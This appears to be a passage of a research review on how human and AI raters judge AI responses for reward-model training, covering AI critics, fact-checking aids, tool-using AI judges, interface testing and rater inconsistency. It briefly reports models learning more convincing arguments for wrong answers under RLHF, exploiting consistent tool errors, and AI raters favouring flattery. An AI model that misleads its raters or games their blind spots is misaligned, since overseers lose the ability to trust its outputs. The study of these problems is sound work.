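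In a further test, the critic examined ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism on the screen. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had criticized, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general. There was also no answer key, so some contractors may have accepted a mistaken criticism.

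The number of comments a critic makes can also distort comparisons. The critic caught more bugs when it made more comments, but it also invented more. In its standard setting, it made about four comments per answer. A rater comparing two programs might just count the comments, so a sound program with four trivial ones would look as bad as a broken program with four serious ones. Raters could also start to favour answers that draw few comments, such as short or conventional ones. McAleese and colleagues tested neither possibility, because their contractors wrote and rated criticisms but did not use them to compare programs.

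### An AI verdict

Si and colleagues gave another group a short explanation with a verdict on whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT generated from the same ten paragraphs shown to the people who got sources. People with the explanation were right 74% of the time, about as often as those with the paragraphs, and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying them.

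The average also hides a large difference between the cases in which ChatGPT was right and those in which it was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

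Each figure in the last column is based on only about 70 judgments, so the smaller differences mean little, but the fall from 49% to 35% is statistically significant. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not clearly solve the problem, though people took the time to read both. Seeing arguments for both sides kept people from simply following ChatGPT, but they also lost much of the benefit when it was right.

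People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. Relying on contradictions is worrying because Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent. A better AI model will give fewer wrong verdicts than ChatGPT did in 2023, but the rest may be harder to recognise.

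Jain and colleagues found the same pattern on their 280 difficult sentences. The 45% in this table follows from their other figures:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

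Quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The checker's reasoning and verdicts made raters follow it whether it was right or wrong, and the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Several obvious remedies did not stop raters from relying too much on the checker. They still did so when the screen warned them that the verdict could be wrong, and when it showed the checker's confidence, which was usually a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also offered some people a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among people without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the checker had got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. People who had the same bonus but saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences.

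Showing people one argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" didn't cause overreliance, but it didn't help either. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. This display had twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it.

The benefit of the quotations did not last. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help over all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice. But people in the later experiments, with and without help, judged about 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first round, so they may have improved partly by taking more time.

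### AI raters with search and code execution

AI raters can use the same tools. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first decides which tools suit a pair of responses. For factual text, it splits each response into single claims and checks each one with a web search. For code and mathematics, it runs programs and can write additional tests. An AI model then uses the results to pick the better response.

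The gains were largest for difficult code. For each of 310 competition problems, the researchers paired a correct solution with a wrong one by GPT-4. Without tools, AI raters picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because they preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code raised the accuracy of one of the stronger raters from 38% to 72%, and that of the much weaker GPT-3.5 from 31% to 71%.

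For long factual answers, the benefit of tools depended on the rater's prompt. The researchers had inserted errors into one response in each pair. With a simple prompt, a GPT-4o rater improved from 63% to 81% when given tools. With a more elaborate prompt that asked it to write its own answer first, it reached 78% without tools, and tools added only 2 points. The elaborate prompt therefore achieved most of what web search did, at a lower cost.

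Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, raters with tools picked the correct solution about 56% of the time. With so few problems, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The GPT-4o rater with the elaborate prompt and no tools did better on these problems, but did worse than the system with tools on another mathematics set. On simple code, where AI raters already scored above 97% without tools, adding tools lowered their scores by up to 9 points.

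These results do not show that human raters would benefit as much from the tools as the system did. The system used its tools on at least 97.8% of the factual, code and mathematics pairs it was designed for, whereas Wen and colleagues' raters, who could run code, tried two or three easy inputs. Findeis and colleagues had the factual pairs judged by three people, who picked the response without inserted errors 76.8% of the time, excluding ties. But these raters worked without the system, so this figure is a baseline and does not measure how much the system would have helped them.

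### Do tools only move the rater's trust?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could defeat the purpose of involving a person. If that is right, giving raters a tool replaces their errors with the tool's.

For verdicts, the evidence mostly supports this. Suppose the accuracy rates in Jain and colleagues' experiment also applied to choices between a correct and an incorrect response. When the checker is right, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss would score the correct response 0.9 higher than the incorrect one if raters had no help, and 1.8 higher if they saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts. When the checker is wrong, the correct response would score 0.5 higher without help but 0.2 lower with it, so the reward model would learn the checker's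 mistakes as if they were human preferences.

Using more raters does not fix this. If raters made their errors independently and the sentences within each group were equally hard, a majority of five would be right about 80% of the time without help and 75% with the verdicts. The verdicts would make a single rater slightly more accurate but a majority less accurate, because a majority is more likely than a single rater to be wrong on sentences that most raters misjudge. Real raters' errors are not fully independent, and seeing the same verdict would make them overlap more.

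The objection is much weaker for tools that return evidence. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw only quotations or Wikipedia paragraphs did no worse than people with no help. Raters who run a program also don't need to trust anyone's opinion of it, and Wen and colleagues' raters made mistakes because they chose easy tests, not because they misread the results. But raters who don't read a source take it on trust, much as they would a verdict, which may be why irrelevant citations won votes in Search Arena.

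Relying more on the tool can also improve ratings if the tool is more accurate than the rater. Jain and colleagues' checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, well above the people in the first round. But a model can learn during training to exploit a mistake that the tool makes every time. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce such consistent biases. Testing whether catching more bugs would lead to a better trained model was too expensive, so they assumed it would. Jain and colleagues and Si and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted judgments either.

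If raters will follow the AI's verdict anyway, a developer may do better to use its labels directly where it is reliable and use people only for the rest. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3% when people had no help, and to 91.3% when they saw the quotations. The researchers had chosen the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which inflates both results. Many of the people who saw the quotations had also taken part in earlier rounds. When practised raters later judged the sentences without help, accuracy over the whole set reached 90.3%, so the quotations may account for only about half of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%.

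## Testing an interface before using its data to train a reward model

Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, which made it hard to tell how much the quotations had helped. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old and new interfaces at the same time, on the same prompts and responses, and assigning raters to one or the other at random. Any difference in the judgments larger than chance would produce then comes from the interface.

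### Setting up the comparison

Each rater can use one interface or both. Having each rater use both cancels out differences between careful and careless people, but the first interface may influence answers in the second. Shi and colleagues had everyone use both, varied which came first and gave each person different pairs in each. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored paintings one at a time, then compared them after a two-day rest meant to make them less likely to remember their scores. Before scoring, they also saw reference paintings that showed the range of quality. But scoring always came first, so familiarity with the paintings could have affected only the comparisons. Having half the raters start with each format is safer.

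The responses used to compare interfaces must differ in the features the developer wants to test. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they preferred in responses, but the English responses of 21 AI models matched only 41% of those preferences. If every response in a test expresses the same values, two interfaces will seem to give those values equal weight, whatever raters think of them.

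### Pairs that differ in one known feature

In ordinary pairs of responses, the longer one is often also more accurate or better formatted. To separate these features, the developer can copy a correct response and make one change to the copy, such as altering a date, adding a paragraph that contains nothing new, or turning prose into a list. Some pairs should also make two features conflict, for example by putting the wrong date in the longer copy.

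Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs by having an AI model exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Rewriting can also change other things, such as an awkward sentence, so the researchers had the model rewrite the text again to remove the exaggeration. They then compared the two rewritten versions, since both show the model's writing habits.

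For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models and AI raters disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. AI raters chose the version that flattered the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. With 100 pairs, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and a majority of three people is noisy, so some of the 39.4% is probably due to inconsistency in the human judgments.

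Rewriting a response twice does not guarantee that only one feature changes. In the paper's example of varying length, the short answer is that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long answer adds jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it also has more information and more jargon. Someone should check every pair by hand before raters see it.

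Raters may penalise a planted error without having checked anything. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) altered the reference lists in answers to scientific questions and showed the answers to four AI raters that could not open the sources. All four chose an answer less often when its references had wrong publication years or scrambled titles. But they penalised wrong past years more than future years, which are plainly impossible. Mixing up the web addresses, so that links led to the wrong papers, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 percentage points. A developer can ask raters to mark the error they found, and include harmless changes to see whether raters penalise those too.

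### Repeating some pairs

Giving raters some pairs twice shows how often they change their minds when the interface stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. At 50 cents per judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Suppose a rater picks their usual favourite in a pair 80% of the time. Two judgments of that pair will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is also the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If raters then judge a pair once in each interface, a 68% match gives no sign that the interface changed their choices, while a match of only 55% means it probably changed some.

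Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to measure an individual's consistency, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. But 100 raters with 20 repeats each would give a precise estimate of the interface's average consistency.

### Estimating feature weights

A logistic regression can estimate how much each feature affects raters' choices. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces the difference between two scores with a weighted sum of differences in features.

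Hou and colleagues applied this method to 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers by 102 researchers. They measured each difference in standard deviations so that features in different units were comparable. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over more sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. Length had no clear effect in this dataset, but in a second dataset of 169 comparisons, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win.

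The two datasets had different raters, questions and AI models as well as different procedures, so the interface may have nothing to do with this gap. These are also correlations, as Hou and colleagues emphasise. Random assignment and planted differences solve both problems, and the regression then needs only one addition, an interaction term that lets each weight change with the interface:

log-odds(rater picks A) = a + b₁·accuracy + b₂·length + b₃·format + N × (c₀ + c₁·accuracy + c₂·length + c₃·format)

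N is 0 for the old interface and 1 for the new one. Accuracy is 1 if only B contains the planted error, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. Length is A's word count minus B's, in hundreds of words, and format is 1 if A has the better formatting and −1 if B does. The b's are the weights under the old interface, and the c's are the changes in those weights under the new one. The constant a measures any tendency to choose the response in A's position, and c₀ measures any change in that tendency.

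The following results are invented:

| Feature | Old weight (b) | Change (c), with margin of error | New weight (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | +0.6 ± 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 extra words | 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Better formatting | 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose A is correct, while B contains the error and is 100 words longer. Ignoring position, A's log-odds under the old interface are 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so raters choose it 48% of the time. Under the new interface they are 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so raters choose it 69% of the time. Only the change in accuracy's weight is clearly different from zero, but even if length's weight had stayed at 0.5, raters would choose A 62% of the time.

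The regression measures weights relative to the randomness in raters' choices, so a weight can grow when that randomness falls, even if raters care no more about the feature. If the new interface had only halved the randomness, all three weights would have doubled, to 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. Comparing the weights with each other avoids this problem. Under the old interface, avoiding the error is worth as much as 80 extra words (0.4/0.5 × 100), and an interface that only reduced randomness would leave that figure unchanged. Under the new interface, avoiding the error is worth 500 extra words, though this figure is rough because the weight of length is uncertain.

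Like a single win rate, the regression can't separate noticing an error from valuing accuracy, so raters should also mark errors after they choose.

### How many judgments to collect

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as DxHF's (from 61.6% to 66.3%) at the 5% significance level, a developer needs, for each interface,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

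With p₁ = 0.616 and p₂ = 0.663, this comes to about 1,630 independent judgments per interface. Shi and colleagues collected 800 per interface. If those judgments had been independent, a real difference of 4.7 points would have reached significance only about half the time. Having each person use both interfaces probably raised that chance.

Several judgments from one rater are worth less than the same number from different raters, because a careful rater tends to be right repeatedly and a careless one wrong repeatedly. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments by the design effect,

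1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is how similar one rater's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (all the same). The table assumes that each rater uses only one interface and that ρ is 0.05, which is a guess a pilot study could replace.

| Judgments per rater | Judgments needed per interface | Raters needed per interface |
|---|---|---|
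| 1 | 1,630 | 1,630 |
| 5 | 1,960 | 390 |
| 20 | 3,190 | 160 |
| 100 | 9,720 | 97 |

With fewer than about 82 raters per interface, no number of judgments per rater would be enough. Raters who work under the same conditions may also resemble one another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the same formula to calculate that 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a ρ of 0.1, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. This is an illustration, because nobody has measured ρ for such teams.

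If each rater uses both interfaces, differences in raters' general carefulness largely cancel out, and the developer needs fewer judgments. But extra raters can't make up for too few response pairs. If an interface's benefit varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate of the average benefit from only ten pairs has a margin of error of about 6 points, however many people judge them.

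The same formula works for planted features. If raters choose the padded response 50% of the time under one interface and 55% under the other, detecting the change takes about 1,560 judgments per interface. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes only about 385. A developer who wants to test several features may be able to detect only large changes.

### Training a reward model under each protocol

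An interface can change raters' answers without much affecting the reward model trained on them. To measure the effect on the model, the developer trains one reward model on the labels from each of the two interfaces being compared, then tests each model under both interfaces.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind for classifying tweets. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved marking hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. One version asked about both categories on a single screen. Others used separate screens, or had people judge a whole batch of tweets for one category before judging them for the other. The share of hate speech labels ranged from 26.8% with a single screen to 33.5% when people first judged the whole batch for hate speech.

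The researchers then trained a separate language model on each version's labels and tested it on labels from all five. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on the others. For hate speech, the models' predictions agreed much more closely (0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect) than the majority labels from the five versions did (0.48 to 0.60). Much of the difference between the labels therefore seems to have been noise that training averaged out. Still, the single-screen version produced the least accurate models for offensive language.

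Bansal and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, did relatively better when judged in the format used to collect their labels. This may be because Kern and colleagues only rearranged the same two questions, while Bansal and colleagues changed the question itself.

For AI responses, each reward model could pick the best of several responses to new prompts. New raters, randomly assigned to an interface, would compare these picks with responses from a common baseline. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

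| Labels used for training | Wins under old interface | Wins under new interface | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 60% | 52% | 55% |
| New interface | 55% | 59% | 64% |

As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, each reward model does better when evaluated with the interface used to collect its training labels, which suggests that the two sets of labels reward different things. The win rates can't show which interface is better, because each was measured using one of the interfaces being tested.

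The last column requires a standard that doesn't depend on either interface, such as problems with known answers, programs with thorough tests, or claims that experts have checked without a deadline. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that raters' approval can't replace such a standard. None exists for tone or taste, so in those cases the developer can only establish that the interfaces produce different judgments and decide which to trust.

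A fair test should also give both interfaces the same budget. If a judgment takes 60 seconds in the old interface and 78 in the new one, the same money buys 30% more labels from the old one. Because training is partly random, the developer should train each reward model several times; Kern and colleagues averaged over ten runs.

### When raters agree on the wrong answer

Agreement between raters can fall when an interface improves, though developers often use it to judge interfaces because it requires no correct answers. Suppose raters compare a correct response with a polished but wrong one, and only those who notice the error choose the correct response. If 10% notice it, two raters agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time, nearly always on the wrong response. If a better interface raises the share who notice to 80%, agreement falls to 68%, even though most raters now choose correctly.

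Testing a reward model on held-out judgments does not reveal the problem either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that held-out judgments from the same group of raters share that group's bias, so a reward model that has learned the bias scores higher for it.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify careful raters without checking their answers. Users compare responses from a stronger and a weaker AI model, and those who pay attention should choose the stronger one more often. In their formula,

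P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½),

η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. Choices alone can't distinguish these cases, so Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate μ. With 50 pairs, that estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide to measure an individual's attentiveness well. And if the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive.

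### Does inconsistency mean there is no preference?

Inconsistent raters raise a different problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers in RLHF data express no preference at all, and that developers should find these before deciding how to combine the rest. They looked at 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, in which a person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types:

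| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A noncommittal answer about Kanye West as a role model gets 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt gets 47 and 1 |
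| Genuine preference | The rater has a real but unsettled view | 1 | A response that agrees with a political statement gets 63 and 85 |

These counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. They also assigned the types partly by the content being rated. For example, they classified erratic ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one reply to "Hello" over another.

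To detect such answers, they propose four tests: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, and compare answers to different items about the same value. They applied the rewording test to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers treat the two requests as equivalent, but maximising power sounds more like ordinary engineering. Their average ratings also differed by 15 points, so some people may have seen a real difference between the requests.

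Removing inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority harm judgments, but this result came from a different analysis, without repeated or reworded items. The analysis compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with their spread across random sets of prompts. It would therefore count someone as inconsistent for carefully distinguishing mild from severe requests within a theme. It would also count someone as consistent for rating nearly everything in a theme close to 100, which may partly explain why the more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

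The majority judgments came from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some labels near the threshold would change after removing any half of the raters, so these counts need to be compared with the count for a random half. The result also doesn't show that the removed raters had no preferences.

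A weak preference would also produce inconsistent answers. Someone who prefers A 75% of the time will give the same answer twice in 62.5% of cases, and someone who prefers A 60% of the time will do so in 52%, barely above chance. Ghafouri and colleagues treat rates near 50% as a likely sign of non-attitudes, though they accept that a 75% preference can be worth training on. A better test is to pool the answers of all the inconsistent raters. If they choose A 60% of the time, whichever side of the screen it is on, their answers still contain information about A that removing them would lose. That information may be about A's length rather than its quality, so the developer also needs planted pairs.

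Consistency alone is also weak evidence that a rater's labels are useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant something else. They also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. The crossed test could answer this by comparing reward models trained on everyone's labels, on the consistent raters' labels, and on labels from a random group of raters the same size as the consistent group.

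### A proposal to audit for raters' stress

An hour-long test may miss changes that develop over weeks of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that AI models then learn to write this way. They have no data showing that this happens. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work but do not usually rank AI responses.

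They calculate that if 20% of judgments come from stressed raters, and stress makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the overall preference shifts by 3 points toward that response. Collecting more judgments doesn't reduce the shift. If the two responses were otherwise evenly matched, the validating one would get a reward about 0.12 higher. Training can then enlarge the effect, depending on how strongly the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

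One of the five predictions is that the longer raters have been exposed to distressing material, the more they should prefer validating responses. Testing this requires records that AI companies do not publish. The other four predictions are about trained models. For example, a model's tendency to validate users should be strong when they describe grief or loneliness and weak when they ask factual questions. That pattern could also have other causes, including a company's decision to make its model warmer.

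The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of a small Tulu 3 model and measure, among other things, how early each response validates the user's feelings. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so the pilot can't test whether human stress had any effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk intend the pilot only to check whether their measures work.

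A developer with its own raters could test the idea more directly. It could write pairs of replies to a distressed user that give the same advice, with only one reply in each pair opening with validation. Raters would see these pairs at random points in their normal work, some after a run of upsetting prompts and some after ordinary ones. The developer could then add an interaction term for recent exposure, like the one for the interface, to see whether raters give validation more weight after upsetting prompts. This would capture only short-term effects. To study months of strain, the developer would have to repeat the test with the same raters over time.
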